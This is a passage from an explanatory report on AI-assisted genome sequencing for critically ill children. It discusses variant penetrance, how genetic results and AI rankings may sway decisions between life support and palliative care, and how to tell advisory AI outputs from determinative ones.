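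A negative result can also go out of date quickly. The child with the *SRP54* variant had a negative test in July 2017, and researchers first linked the gene to the disease that November. Reanalysing old data can therefore produce a diagnosis. *Advancing the diagnosis of rare neuromuscular and neurological diseases* reports that Solve-RD, a European project, diagnosed 11.6% of 3,788 families by reanalysing their data. A later diagnosis may come too late for a child in intensive care, but it can still help her parents if they want another baby.

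### Accuracy and ancestry

Children from populations poorly represented in genetic databases may receive more false positives as well as more VUS. A harmless variant that is fairly common in such a population will look rare in the databases, so the laboratory will give it points for rarity. If a predictor has already contributed 4 points, another 2 raise the probability that the variant is pathogenic from 68% to 90% and turn a VUS into a likely pathogenic variant. In a child from a well-studied population, the laboratory would see that many healthy people carry the variant and would probably dismiss it.

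GEM is meant to correct for this by estimating the child's ancestry and using variant frequencies from the matching population, which can only work if the database contains enough people from that population. According to the Broad Institute, the popEVE model did not perform worse in people from underrepresented backgrounds, and one of its developers told BIST that it helps to correct the imbalance. This is plausible because much of popEVE's information comes from other species. But the claim comes from the people who built the model, and it covers only one predictor, while a laboratory's final classification also relies on population databases and earlier case reports.

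The main results for GEM and o3 are not broken down by ancestry, so a hospital cannot tell whether 92% or 94% would apply to its own patients. DeepRare's results from Shanghai and Hunan show that a system can work well outside Europe and North America, but they do not compare ancestries within one hospital. If databases cover a child's population poorly, her parents' blood samples may be especially useful, because they can show that a variant is *de novo* even when the databases contain little about it.

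## What does a correct variant call say about the child's future?

If tests of the parents' blood allow the laboratory to correctly classify the girl's *KCNQ2* variant as pathogenic, her parents will know that it can cause disease, but they won't yet know whether she will walk, talk or breathe on her own. The decision about her ventilator depends mostly on questions like these.

### Five steps from a variant to the ventilator

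Anyone who argues from the girl's genome to ending her life support has to accept five claims:

1. The variant is pathogenic.
2. It explains her present illness.
3. The illness will be severe in her case.
4. No available treatment would help enough.
5. Continued life support would do her more harm than good.

Variant effect predictors and rankers provide very little evidence about how severe the illness will be in a particular child. Doctors have to predict that from earlier patients with the same disease and from the child's own condition.

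The doubts accumulate, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose the laboratory is 90% sure that the variant is pathogenic, the usual minimum for "likely pathogenic". The doctors put the chance that it explains her seizures at 95% if it is pathogenic, and the chance of a severe course at 80% if it does explain them. The chance that all three claims are true is then 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.80, or about 68%, even though each seemed fairly safe by itself.

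| What changes | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.80 | 0.68 |
| The laboratory becomes 99% sure that the variant is pathogenic | 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.80 | 0.75 |
| The laboratory becomes completely sure | 1.00 × 0.95 × 0.80 | 0.76 |
| The doctors become 90% sure of a severe course | 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.90 | 0.77 |

A perfect classification would raise the result only to 76%. A neurologist who could predict the girl's course somewhat better would help slightly more. If there is also a 10% chance that some treatment would work, the original 68% falls to 62%. Hospitals that expect more accurate software to settle such cases will probably be disappointed, because it mainly improves the chance that the classification is correct.

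The multiplication is valid only if each figure assumes that the earlier claims are true, and people rarely estimate so carefully. The claims also may not be independent. A laboratory may count the girl's signs as evidence that the variant is pathogenic, and her doctors may count the same signs again as evidence that it explains her illness. If someone recorded the signs wrongly, both figures are too high.

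Her total risk of a severe course is higher than 68%. In this example, there is a 14.5% chance that the variant is harmless or unrelated to her seizures. If half of the children with unexplained seizures like hers do badly, this possibility adds about 7 percentage points, for a total of roughly 76%. Her doctors could therefore be right to expect a bad outcome even if the laboratory is wrong about the cause. But the mistake would still matter, because a different cause might be treatable.

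The claim that life support would do more harm than good is a value judgement, so it has no place in this calculation. It depends partly on facts, such as how much pain the ventilator causes and whether the girl can be comforted or responds to her parents' voices. But two people can agree on every such fact and still disagree about whether a short life with severe disability is worth the burdens of treatment. In the December 2025 article *Managing the Uncertainty of “Precision” While Navigating Goals of Care*, Cortezzo, Callahan and seven other American neonatologists argue that the value of a genetic prognosis depends on what it is worth to the family that receives it. They add that such a prognosis often concerns disability, and that people's views of disability leave room for bias.

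### Penetrance and severity

The 80% in the example does not separate penetrance from severity. *Guidance for estimating penetrance of monogenic disease-causing variants in population cohorts* (Wright, Sharp and colleagues, 2024) defines penetrance as the probability that a person with a pathogenic variant develops the disease at all. Severity is how ill affected people become, and it can vary widely among people with the same variant. According to the Genomics Education Programme of England's health service, very few genotypes are completely penetrant, and for the others nobody can predict which carriers will fall ill.

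A correctly identified variant in the gene *RB1* doesn't mean a child will certainly develop retinoblastoma, an eye cancer of early childhood. Everyone has two copies of *RB1*, and either one is enough to keep retinal cells from dividing out of control. A child who inherits the predisposition has one faulty copy in every cell, but a tumour begins only if a retinal cell also loses the second copy, which is partly a matter of chance. *RB1 Sequence Variants in Retinoblastoma* gives the conventional figure for penetrance, the share of these children who develop a tumour, as 90%.

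*Pedigree analysis of an unusual low penetrance retinoblastoma mutation* (McDermott, Nyalakonda and Schefler, 2025) describes a family in which several generations carried an *RB1* variant without symptoms. The family includes identical twins whose outcomes differed. Any program that reads only inherited DNA would have to make the same prediction for both twins.

The severity of the cancer varies too. *Revisiting low penetrance retinoblastoma* compiled data on 250 carriers from published reports of families in which the variant often causes no tumour. Among patients with the relevant data, 65% had cancer in only one eye, compared with 15% in a group with the classical inherited form. They were also diagnosed later, at a median age of 13 months instead of 6.5. The variants in these families had somewhat lower scores on CADD, a program that predicts how damaging a variant is. A predictor's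 score may therefore be slightly informative about the course of a disease, but, as with popEVE, the difference is only between groups.

### Why studies of patients overstate the risk

If 100 people carry a variant and 30 of them become ill, doctors may sequence only those 30 and publish their cases. The other 70 have no reason to be tested, so it looks as if everyone with the variant gets the disease. Testing relatives only partly corrects this, because researchers tend to find families in which several people are ill. Severity is overestimated for a similar reason. A child who walks a few months late is less likely to have her genome sequenced than a child on a ventilator, so published descriptions make the disease look more severe than it is.

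Researchers can now start from the DNA instead, searching the genomes of large groups of volunteers for a variant and then checking who has been ill. A team at the University of Exeter did this for *RB1* in a preprint posted in December 2025, *Prevalence and Penetrance of Heritable Retinoblastoma in Two Adult Population Cohorts*. Fewer than a third of the adults with risky variants had ever had retinoblastoma, compared with more than 90% in early studies, according to Hindustan Times' *Should every baby’s DNA be sequenced?* Caroline Wright, who conducted the study, told the newspaper that "historically people have equated genetic information with certainty". An older study of one Taiwanese family, *Low penetrance of retinoblastoma for p.V654L mutation of the RB1 gene*, found tumours in only 4 of 11 carriers (36%).

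Other genes show the same pattern as *RB1*. The Exeter team examined more than 50 genes for 15 diseases in nearly a million volunteers and found that the link between variant and disease was usually weaker than earlier research had suggested, according to the University of Exeter's *Large-scale population studies needed to reduce risks from newborn genome screening*. Another group looked for inherited retinal diseases among 317,964 Americans. HealthDay's *Population penetrance of inherited retinal degeneration linked genotypes lower than expected* reports that, of the 481 people whose genotype should cause such a disease, between 9.4% and 28.1% had a matching diagnosis, depending on how broadly the researchers defined one.

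These population figures, by contrast, can be too low. In the preprint *Long-term Penetrance of Disease Variants in Genes Prioritized for Genomic Newborn Screening*, which has not passed peer review, Gold, Zouk and colleagues (2026) studied 54 genes for treatable diseases. Among 82 carriers in a Boston hospital group's biobank, diagnosis codes identified 32 as affected (39.0%), but full medical records showed symptoms or a diagnosis in 49 (59.8%). One woman had muscle pain for years that clinicians dismissed before a blood test pointed to the muscle disease her variant predicted.

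Gold and colleagues used the same gap to correct the penetrance estimate for UK Biobank, a large study of British volunteers, raising it from 7.7% to 28.4%. The correction assumes that British diagnosis codes miss as many cases as the Boston ones did. It may be too large, because people who join a hospital's biobank probably have more symptoms. The retinal researchers also checked eye scans of UK Biobank volunteers, which don't depend on a recorded diagnosis, and still found disease in only 16.1% to 27.9% of the people with the same variants.

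More important for intensive care, adult biobanks contain few people with severe childhood disorders, because children who died never joined and survivors with profound disabilities rarely volunteer. The true penetrance of *RB1* variants in newborns is therefore probably between the two estimates, and it differs between variants.

The estimated risk from a variant can differ by a factor of about nine depending on who is tested. *Expert consensus on the reporting and clinical follow up of individuals* compares two groups of people with variants in *RET*, a gene linked to thyroid cancer. Neither group was selected because of the disease. Their risk of the cancer by age 75 was 2.2% in UK Biobank and 19.3% among patients of an American health system. *Inherited Cancer Risk Continuum* says more generally that any estimate of penetrance needs to account for the setting of the test.

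### A child who is already ill

Unlike a healthy volunteer, the girl with seizures already has signs of a disease, so low penetrance matters less in her case. Retinoblastoma, for example, affects about 1 in 20,000 children. If an *RB1* variant causes it in 30% of carriers, a carrier's risk is still about 6,000 times the ordinary risk. When a child has both the tumour and the variant, doctors can be nearly certain that the variant is responsible, and the new population studies hardly weaken that diagnosis.

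They matter in intensive care mainly in two situations. In one, the laboratory finds a variant for a disease the child shows no sign of, such as an *RB1* variant in a newborn with heart failure. Her parents may take this to mean that she will also get cancer, though she may well not, and this could influence a decision about her heart. The newborn needs eye examinations, but the variant is a poor reason to stop life-prolonging treatment.

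The other situation is more common. A child has some features of a disease, and the doctors predict the rest. The girl has seizures now, and they need to judge whether she will also be unable to walk or speak. Each future problem has its own penetrance, which doctors would need to know for newborns whose symptoms began as hers did. Published cases may overstate these risks, and biobanks may understate them. The best source would be hospital follow-up of every infant with the diagnosis, including those who went home and did fairly well, but most rare diseases have too few patients.

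The record of past cases also reflects earlier treatment decisions. If doctors and parents usually end life support after a certain diagnosis, the children die, and later families hear that nearly all such children die. Cortezzo and colleagues mention trisomy 18, a condition caused by an extra chromosome. A neonatologist who doesn't know the recent literature may tell parents that their baby will die soon after birth, although some babies with trisomy 18 survive, with varying amounts of treatment. The article also describes the reverse mistake, in which a geneticist who relies on reports of mild cases may reassure the parents of an infant with several life-threatening malformations.

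### Baby Adam and three possible results

Cortezzo and colleagues explore these problems through a hypothetical patient, "Baby Adam". He is 23 days old, was born at term, and has had very weak muscles since birth. He needs a ventilator, though at fairly low settings, and several attempts to take him off it have failed. Brain imaging, the standard newborn screen and a test for missing or extra pieces of chromosome have not explained his illness. His parents are considering a tracheostomy, a surgical opening in the windpipe through which a ventilator can support him for months or years.

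Before any genome sequencing, Adam's doctors agree that his condition is severe and unlikely to improve. On that basis, they conclude that continuing the ventilator and stopping it are both within the zone of parental discretion, meaning that his parents may ethically choose either. The parents ask for rapid sequencing because they hope it will help them choose.

In the first version of the story, the laboratory finds pathogenic variants in both copies of the gene *TBCD*. The geneticists say that this explains Adam's symptoms and that his breathing and muscle tone will not improve. Children with this disease have severe disabilities and worsening seizures, and they do not walk or speak. The disease has no cure or specific treatment. Each later pregnancy would carry a 25% risk of the disease. There is some reason to trust a prognosis like this more than the old figure for *RB1*, because the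 University of Exeter expects less overdiagnosis in diseases that require faults in both copies of a gene.

Most of the steps from variant to prognosis are therefore about as secure as they ever get. Adam's parents are devastated, and they spend less time in the unit and put off further conversations. The doctors still have to find out what the parents hope for and what kind of life they would consider acceptable for Adam. Parents who accept the laboratory's whole report could still want either to take him home on a ventilator or to hold him while he dies in comfort.

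In the second version, Adam has a *de novo* deletion in *PAX5*. It is a known cause of delayed development, intellectual disability and autism in older children, but nobody has reported that it makes newborns ill. The deletion is pathogenic, and a ranking program might reasonably put it first, but it may have nothing to do with his weak muscles. If the laboratory is 99% sure that the deletion is harmful and the doctors see only a 20% chance that it explains his breathing failure (again an invented figure), the chance that it is both harmful and the cause of that failure is about 20%. The classification would be correct but would barely help with the decision about the tracheostomy.

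The *PAX5* finding could also mislead the family in either direction. Adam's parents might take the moderate disabilities of older children with *PAX5* deletions as a forecast for him and overlook the undiagnosed disease that keeps him on a ventilator. Or they might add the two problems together and give up. Cortezzo and colleagues think that a named diagnosis will help some families and make the decision harder for others. Adam's parents find it harder.

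In the third version, the test finds nothing. "Now what are we supposed to do?" Adam's parents ask, although the doctors had warned them that this could happen. The result doesn't rule out a genetic disease, and his lungs and muscles haven't changed. Cortezzo and colleagues worry that people will read their own inclinations into the result. Some will take the lack of a genetic cause as a sign that Adam may recover, and go ahead with the tracheostomy. Others will call him a medical mystery with no path to survival, and stop the ventilator. A third reaction is to delay the decision while looking for more tests and second opinions.

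### When a result may limit what doctors offer

Cortezzo and colleagues argue that clinicians should not use genetic results to withhold treatment they would otherwise consider appropriate, unless the diagnosis shows that death is imminent. Adam's *TBCD* disease is terrible, but his diagnosis doesn't show that, so the doctors should still offer the tracheostomy.

For a child who is already critically ill, a diagnosis with a poor outlook can also make comfort care a reasonable choice that it was not before, while one with a good outlook can make intensive care obligatory. Cortezzo and colleagues say that in most cases the child's own signs remain the main guide to which options are permissible, because the same genetic disease can vary so much between patients.

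If the laboratory or its software is wrong, a rule against limiting treatment on genetic grounds leaves the family with the choice, and the child's progress may reveal the mistake. This is a practical advantage, even though doctors already decline to offer treatments they consider futile and one could argue that a certain diagnosis is at least as good a reason as a bad scan. Cortezzo and colleagues don't say how near death must be to count as imminent, and the history of trisomy 18 suggests that doctors can be too quick to call a condition lethal. Their paper covers newborns and genome results in general, and doesn't consider AI. Its reasoning seems to apply at least as strongly to a variant that software found, and to older children, whose longer medical histories give doctors more to go on than DNA.

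The article also proposes a routine for the conversations, with the mnemonic PICTURE: preparation, interdisciplinary work, consistency, transparency, uncertainty acknowledgement, recognizing limitations, and engagement. Neonatologists, geneticists and palliative care specialists meet before the test and again when the result arrives, and jointly explain the result to the parents. The palliative care doctor helps the parents work out what matters most to them.

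The framework's most useful part is probably the conversation before the test, when the team asks the parents what they would do with each possible result. Some parents may find that, given their child's condition, they would make the same decision whatever the result. They can then decline sequencing, or have it done to inform future pregnancies and not use it in the decision about life support. The framework is based on its creators' experience, and they call for research into whether it helps families. Many hospitals also lack one or more of the specialists, so Cortezzo and colleagues suggest video consultations.

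### "Untreatable" is a claim with a date

Only one step, whether any treatment would help, can change completely while the child is still in hospital. KJ Muldoon was born in August 2024 with severe CPS1 deficiency, a disorder in which the liver lacks an enzyme it needs to dispose of ammonia. The ammonia builds up and damages the brain, and about half of affected babies die early. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that doctors at Children's Hospital of Philadelphia had offered his parents comfort care soon after the diagnosis, when he was about a week old. His parents chose treatment instead.

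Doctors kept KJ's ammonia down with a low-protein diet and drugs, and considered him for a liver transplant. Meanwhile, researchers designed a gene-editing therapy for one of his two faulty variants. It uses a base editor, a molecule that changes a single letter of DNA, packed in tiny fat particles that travel to the liver. He received the first dose in February 2025, at about six months old. His doctors reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that he could soon eat more protein and needed less of the drug that removes excess nitrogen. He went home that June. The published follow-up covered only a few weeks, and his doctors did not claim to have cured him.

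A report that called KJ's variants disease-causing was correct in both August and February, and so was the statement that the disease is often fatal. But anyone who had told his parents that no new treatment would ever become available would have been wrong within months.

KJ's recovery doesn't show that the doctors were wrong to offer comfort care. Drugs and a transplant existed for his disease, but the treatment was burdensome and the odds were poor. Nobody could promise a new therapy, and his parents could have defensibly chosen comfort care on what was known that week. For every child like KJ, there are many others for whom no laboratory is working on a therapy. His case was also technically favourable because the fat particles reach the liver easily. Nerve cells in the brain are much harder to reach, so his recovery gives the parents of the girl with *KCNQ2* little reason to expect the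 same for her.

Her doctors can still check on the day of the meeting whether the disease is untreatable. They can search trial registries, call the few specialists who study the gene, and ask how long a treatment would take to arrive and what the wait would be like for the girl. A language model that summarises the disease from older literature may leave out a therapy that appeared last month, so somebody should look for newer evidence before repeating its answer to her parents.

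## Do genetic results change the choice between treatment and palliative care?

Researchers have often counted how many critically ill children receive different care after a genetic result, but have seldom separated changes towards treatment from changes towards comfort care. The same total may therefore include both a child who starts an effective drug and a child whose parents agree to end life support.

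### How often sequencing changes care

*Rapid genomic sequencing for genetic disease diagnosis and therapy* (Kingsmore, Nofsinger and Ellsworth, 2024) pooled 44 studies of 3,609 infants and children in 12 countries. On average, 37% of the children received a genetic diagnosis, and doctors changed the care of 26%. The review does not divide the 26% into treatment and comfort care. Its authors work at Rady's genomics institute, which ran several of the studies.

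Studies use "changed care" to cover many different outcomes. *Lessons learned*, a review of sequencing for undiagnosed diseases, lists new medical or surgical treatment, tests for relatives, advice about the risk to future children, and the involvement of palliative care. In *Genetic Testing in the NICU* (the neonatal intensive care unit), Callahan reviewed such studies and found that they tend to highlight changes in therapy, although these are rare. She adds that they count a new seizure drug the same way whether or not the seizures stop.

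The figures and the level of detail vary considerably across four studies. NSIGHT2 was a randomised trial at Rady, and Project Baby Bear brought rapid sequencing to five Californian hospitals. The third study tested 38 older children at Rady, and the fourth, Little Falcon, is the programme at Al Jalila Children's Hospital in Dubai.

| Study | Children | Received a diagnosis | Care changed | Separate figure for comfort care |
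|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSIGHT2 | 213, under 4 months | 19% to 46%, depending on the test | 28% | None in the published summaries |
| Project Baby Bear | 184, under 1 year | 40% | 32% | None |
| Older children at Rady | 38, from 4 months to 18 years | 45% | 11% during intensive care | Yes |
| Little Falcon | 100, mostly under 1 year | 53% | No figure in the press report | None in the press report |

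Every infant in NSIGHT2 had some form of sequencing, so the trial could compare tests with each other but couldn't compare testing with no testing. According to *Measurement of genetic diseases as a cause of mortality in infants*, the researchers also excluded infants for whom a diagnosis was very unlikely to change care, which would raise the share of infants whose care changed. *Rapid Whole-Genome Sequencing in Critically Ill Infants and Children* reports that doctors called the result useful or very useful for 154 of 201 infants (77%). But *Provider Perceptions of the Impact of Rapid Whole Genome Sequencing* reports changes in management at a rate of only 28%, so doctors found many results useful even when they didn't change care.

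Negative results can change care too. In the fastest NSIGHT2 group, which had 24 infants, Kingsmore and colleagues report a diagnosis for 46% and a change in care for 63%. Care must therefore have changed for at least four infants who had no diagnosis.

*Project Baby Bear* (Dimmock, Caylor and colleagues, 2021) lists the treatment changes. Doctors added a drug for 16 infants, stopped one for 8 and changed the diet of 9. They added an operation for 5 infants and cancelled one for 16. Experts also estimated that sequencing shortened the hospital stays of 30 infants by a total of 457 to 592 days.

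None of these figures shows how many families chose comfort care. A cancelled tracheostomy may mean the child didn't need one, or that the parents decided against long-term ventilation. A shorter stay may end with the child going home or dying. *The Role of Genetic Testing in Palliative Care Decisions* (Mowery and Brunelli, 2025) notes that in several cases the stay was shorter because the family and doctors had ended life support. Dimmock and colleagues report that for other families, a firm diagnosis led to a tracheostomy and a ventilator at home.

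One baby in the Californian programme resembled the girl with seizures. The usual drugs had failed, and the baby needed substantial help with breathing. Sequencing found no cause. The team then confirmed that the raw data had good coverage of every gene known to cause newborn seizures that have a specific treatment. The parents felt reassured that they were not missing such a treatment, and moved their baby to comfort care. They learned much more than they would have from a report that said only "no diagnosis", because the team had asked a narrow question and checked that the data were good enough to answer it.

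### Older children

The small study of 38 older children (average age 5.7 years) lists what happened to each of the 17 who received a diagnosis. Six started or changed a drug or blood product because of the diagnosis, and four received palliative care. For five others, the diagnosis led to monitoring or tests for relatives, or made a biopsy unnecessary.

Some treatment changes were very specific. A 16-year-old girl whose heart had stopped at home had a variant in *RYR2*, which can cause dangerous heart rhythms, so her doctors added the drug flecainide. A 19-month-old boy with septic shock had an inherited lack of antibodies. His doctors had planned to check his antibody level weekly, but after the result they recommended checking every day or two and began replacement at a level twice as high.

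A 22-month-old girl repeatedly stopped breathing in her sleep, and her parents slept next to her to stimulate her breathing. They were reluctant to discuss goals of care while nobody could explain the problem. "It's like they are guessing," her father said of the doctors. Sequencing found a likely pathogenic variant in the gene *NALCN*. Her parents then stopped searching for answers and focused on taking her home and keeping her comfortable, with a mask ventilator at night. She received palliative care and breathing support together, so a study would be wrong to count her case as a move from treatment to palliative care.

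All five children who died in intensive care were among the 21 without a diagnosis. Five deaths are too few to show that a diagnosis protects a child, but they are a reason not to assume that genetic results usually lead to the end of life support. The researchers reported no variants of uncertain significance (VUS) to the doctors because the study's ethics board did not allow it, so the results don't show how doctors handle them.

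The National reports that 53% of the 100 children in Dubai received a diagnosis, compared with 30% under the earlier approach of running one test after another. A neonatologist there told the newspaper that earlier diagnosis often leads to personalised care and altered outcomes. This may well be true, but we can't compare it with the Californian results without figures.

### Palliative care after a diagnosis

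In *Palliative care outcomes for critically ill children after rapid whole genome sequencing*, Perofsky, Doshi and colleagues reviewed the charts of 536 acutely ill children who had rapid sequencing between July 2016 and November 2019. Of these, 152 (28.4%) received a diagnosis. Compared with the others, the diagnosed children had more changes to their code status (the instructions on whether to attempt resuscitation), more palliative care consultations in hospital and more palliative care at home.

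Fifty-seven children had some palliative intervention, and 53% of them had a diagnosis. That is about 30 of the 152 diagnosed children (20%) and 27 of the 384 undiagnosed ones (7%). Among these 57, the diagnosed children saw a palliative care team sooner (p = 0.008). When doctors removed a child's breathing tube to allow a comfortable death, they also did so sooner if the child had a diagnosis (p = 0.015).

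One comparison supports the idea that the genetic results themselves affected the choice. Perofsky and colleagues found no difference between diagnosed and undiagnosed children in palliative decisions made before the result arrived. If the diagnosed children had simply been sicker from the start, we would expect their families to have chosen palliative care more often even before the result. But there may have been too few early decisions to reveal a difference, and some diseases get worse only later. The researchers leave open whether the diagnosis or the underlying disease was responsible.

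They also found fewer emergency visits, intensive care admissions and unplanned intubations after a diagnosis. This might reflect better planning at home, but it might also reflect deaths, since children who have died no longer need emergency care.

Mowery and Brunelli describe a survey they helped conduct, which asked palliative care providers about 56 infants in one high-level neonatal unit. The researchers chose these providers because they follow a family for days or weeks, while neonatologists work in shifts and may see only part of the decision.

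Of the infants whose care shifted to comfort, 73% had undergone genetic testing. Among those tested, 44% had a positive result, 32% a negative one and 22% an uncertain one. The providers rated the severity of the illness, including pain and suffering, as the most important of the families' concerns. The most important clinical factor was the lack of suitable treatment, followed by the expected effect on the child's development. Asked directly about genetic testing, providers said it had a relatively minor effect on the decision, though a somewhat larger one after a positive result. They gave similar answers about orders not to resuscitate or intubate.

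A genetic result may, however, be why doctors say there is no suitable treatment or expect severe disability. A provider who rates "lack of treatment" highly and "genetic testing" low may then be attributing part of the test's influence to the lack of treatment. Mowery and Brunelli acknowledge this for treatment options. The survey also relied on providers' memories of the families' reasons, and the parents might have described them differently.

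*Genetic Testing and Challenges in a Level IV Midwestern NICU* (2026) reports results consistent with the survey. Of 774 infants in an American unit, 133 had genetic tests, and a third of those received a diagnosis. Redirection of care was associated with critical illness but not with a genetic diagnosis. Because about 70% of the tested infants were not critically ill, many families who received a diagnosis had no decision to make about life support.

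### When the sickest children are the ones tested

Suppose a hospital sequences 100 gravely ill children and 100 who are less ill, and diagnoses half of the first group and a fifth of the second. Suppose also that the results don't influence any decisions, so 60% of the gravely ill children and 10% of the others move to comfort care whether or not they receive a diagnosis.

| Group | Diagnosed | Of these, comfort care | Undiagnosed | Of these, comfort care |
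|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravely ill | 50 | 30 | 50 | 30 |
| Less ill | 20 | 2 | 80 | 8 |
| All | 70 | 32 (46%) | 130 | 38 (29%) |

A researcher who compared only the totals would find comfort care much more common after a diagnosis, even though no result changed a decision in this invented hospital. Comparing similarly ill children would correct the error here. That comparison is harder in a real unit, because the disease that causes the positive test also makes the child ill, often in ways that a severity score misses.

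Timing also distorts the comparison, because a child has to live long enough to be tested. At one neonatal unit, 170 of the 2,670 infants admitted from 2011 to 2015 died. Those whose doctors had looked for a genetic or metabolic disorder died at a median age of 92 days, and the others at 17.5 days. Redirection of care was about equally common in the two groups, at 86% and 79%. Doctors had more time to investigate babies who survived the first weeks, so the age difference doesn't show that testing prolonged their lives.

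Families may also wait for a result before deciding. Mowery and Brunelli cite experts who expect doctors and parents to become less willing to move to comfort care without a definite diagnosis, even when the child's condition already shows the disease is incurable. Testing could then delay comfort care for some children and bring it forward for others. An average across all children would hide both effects.

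Randomisation could separate the effect of a genetic result from the effect of the disease. A trial of 354 infants came close by giving half of the families the results after 15 days and the other half after 60. Mowery and Brunelli report that at least 20% of the infants had changes in care, and that these changes were more than three times as likely after a pathogenic result as after an uncertain or negative one. The trial found no difference in deaths or length of stay, so there is no sign that earlier results led to many more deaths. However, a trial of this size could easily miss a modest effect, and lives saved by treatment could offset earlier deaths in comfort care. The published summary gives no separate count of moves to comfort care.

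Such trials are getting harder to run. In an earlier trial, NSIGHT1, 31% of infants in the rapid sequencing group received a diagnosis within 28 days, compared with 3% of those in the standard testing group. Kingsmore and colleagues write that the trial stopped early because of a loss of equipoise, meaning doctors were no longer uncertain which group was better off. Few hospitals would now agree to withhold a critically ill child's result for two months.

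### An experiment with imaginary infants

In a 2022 experiment, Callahan and her team wrote four short cases about hypothetical patients, each in two versions that differed only in the genetic information. They randomly assigned each neonatologist one version of each case. The 551 who responded rated how strongly they would recommend different kinds of care on a five-point scale.

The table gives the effect sizes (Cohen's *d*) from 2 Minute Medicine's *Psychological experiment suggests genetic testing may influence neonatologists’ clinical*. Cohen's *d* is the difference between the two groups' average answers divided by the typical spread of the answers.

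| Infant in the case | What the genetic version added | Less support for intensive treatment | More support for palliative care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe chronic lung disease | A VUS in a gene for surfactant, which keeps the lungs open | 0.55 (tracheostomy and feeding tube) | 0.46 |
| Sepsis | Williams syndrome, discovered incidentally | 0.35 (central line) | 0.37 |
| Severely underdeveloped lungs | A genetic cause instead of too little amniotic fluid | No figure given | 0.24 |
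| Worsening muscle weakness | An exome result still pending | Not applicable | No significant effect on readiness to discuss goals of care |

A *d* of 0.55 is a moderate effect. If the answers roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen doctor who read about the VUS would be less favourable to the tracheostomy than a randomly chosen doctor from the other group about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. For a *d* of 0.24, the figure is about 57%. The genetic information therefore shifted opinion noticeably, but it did not change a group that wanted to treat into one that wanted to stop.

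The VUS case is probably the most worrying, because professional guidance says that such a variant should not guide care. Cortezzo and colleagues concede that this guidance is often difficult to follow. One could defend a small shift, because a genetic lung disease is somewhat more likely after a VUS in a surfactant gene than after a normal result. The comparison group also read that the genetic tests were unremarkable, which may have encouraged those doctors to treat. But most VUS that laboratories reclassify move towards benign, so it is hard to justify a larger shift here than in any of the other cases.

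Williams syndrome usually causes mild to moderate cognitive delay, but it did not affect the infant's short-term outlook. A central line, a tube into a large vein for giving drugs and fluids, is a fairly ordinary treatment for a baby with sepsis. The doctors seem to have been responding to the expected disability. In this case and the VUS case, doctors who read the version with the genetic result were more likely to name pain and suffering as a major factor (p = 0.01 in both), although the descriptions were otherwise identical.

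Both versions of the third case gave the same prognosis, yet doctors favoured palliative care more when the cause was genetic (p = 0.04). They may have assumed that a genetic disease would bring further problems that the case did not mention, or the word "genetic" may have sounded more final. The effect was small, and the evidence for it is the weakest of the three. The p-value for the pending test was 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, so it is weak evidence that waiting for a result has no influence.

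### From imaginary cases to real ones

The experiment randomly assigned each doctor a version of the case, so differences in how sick the children were can't explain the results. The genetic information must have caused any differences beyond what chance would explain. No chart review can establish this. But the experiment measured recommendations on a questionnaire, whereas a real doctor meets the parents, examines the child for days and can call a geneticist. A line about a gene also stands out more in a one-paragraph case than in a thick medical record, so the experiment may overstate the effect.

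About 2,600 neonatologists received the questionnaire, and 21% completed it. That response rate seems too low to call robust, as 2 Minute Medicine does. Those who answered may have had stronger views about genetics than their colleagues. The experiment also did not include doctors who treat older children. Older children have longer medical histories, so a genetic result might dominate the discussion less.

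Lantos, in *Trashing genomics*, sees the experiment as evidence of unwarranted pessimism and points out that not every change in management is good. He is right about the VUS. The other cases are less clear, since families may reasonably care about disability, and a doctor who ignored it would not be serving them. The problem is that the doctors changed their recommendations before any parent had said what mattered to them. Parents often hear the result from the same doctors. Mowery and Brunelli cite a national survey in which 95% of neonatologists were responsible for discussing genetic results with families, and about 19% had no medical geneticist on site.

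In *How Neonatologists Use Genetic Information*, Callahan, Mueller and colleagues (2025) interviewed 28 neonatologists about how they had used genetic tests in specific cases from their own practice. The doctors said that a diagnosis rarely changed day-to-day treatment directly. It shaped their predictions, which then shaped discussions about goals of care and the timing of devices such as a ventilator or feeding tube. Some used the label "genetic" to make sense of an unusual baby even without a specific diagnosis, which fits the third case in the experiment. The doctors also felt responsible for not treating genes as destiny and for keeping prejudice against disability out of their decisions.

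Parents value the predictions too. Clinical Futures, a research centre at Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, describes a survey of 143 parents and 71 intensive care doctors about 154 infants who had rapid genetic testing at the hospital. Both groups found the testing useful mainly for prognosis and reassurance.

The experiment and the survey of palliative care providers conflict less than they appear to, because a genetic result can moderately influence a decision while the severity of the illness remains the main reason for it. People are also poor judges of what has influenced them, so a doctor who became more pessimistic after reading about a gene may sincerely remember only how ill the child was. Most plausibly, genetic results seldom decide between treatment and palliative care on their own, but they do shift some decisions, including when they should not.

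None of these studies randomised the use of AI or compared decisions made with and without it. Kingsmore and colleagues describe laboratories where experts interpret the variants by hand, where AI does it, or where they work together, so AI may have contributed to some of the results that families received. Contemporary Pediatrics (2026) reports that the neonatologist who led the vignette experiment now wants more research on how accurate genetic prognoses are and how they influence care. A similar vignette experiment would work for AI. Half of the doctors could read that the laboratory found a VUS, and the other half could read that an AI system had also ranked this VUS first. If the second group recommended palliative care more often, the ranking would have influenced them even though the variant was still classified as uncertain.

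## When is an AI output advice, and when does it decide?

If that experiment found an effect, a ranking that was officially only advice would have changed what doctors recommend. An AI output is *advisory* if a person weighs it with other evidence and can set it aside. It is *determinative* if it determines what happens next, either by rule or because nobody is able to question it. So even when a hospital reserves every decision for a doctor, an AI output can still determine some of them if nobody is able to question it.

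The rules set formal authority, such as who must sign a report and who may refuse to. Effective authority is how often the AI's output settles the matter in practice. Cases where doctors and the AI disagree are more informative about effective authority than their rate of agreement, which is a poor measure because both may simply be right. To find these disagreements, doctors have to write down their own view before they see the AI's output.

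Suppose two hospitals each compare the doctors' first view with the AI's for 200 children, and at both hospitals the two match in 180 cases. In the 20 disagreements, the final decision follows the AI 17 times (85%) at the first hospital and 5 times (25%) at the second. Overall agreement with the AI is then 98.5% and 92.5%, which looks similar despite the large difference in how disagreements were settled. The first hospital's 85% isn't necessarily bad, since the AI may have been right in most of those 17 cases, but it means the hospital depends on the AI's accuracy far more than its rules suggest. The tests of GEM, DeepRare and o3 measured how often the software was right, not how often final decisions followed it when doctors had first disagreed.

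### Five levels of authority

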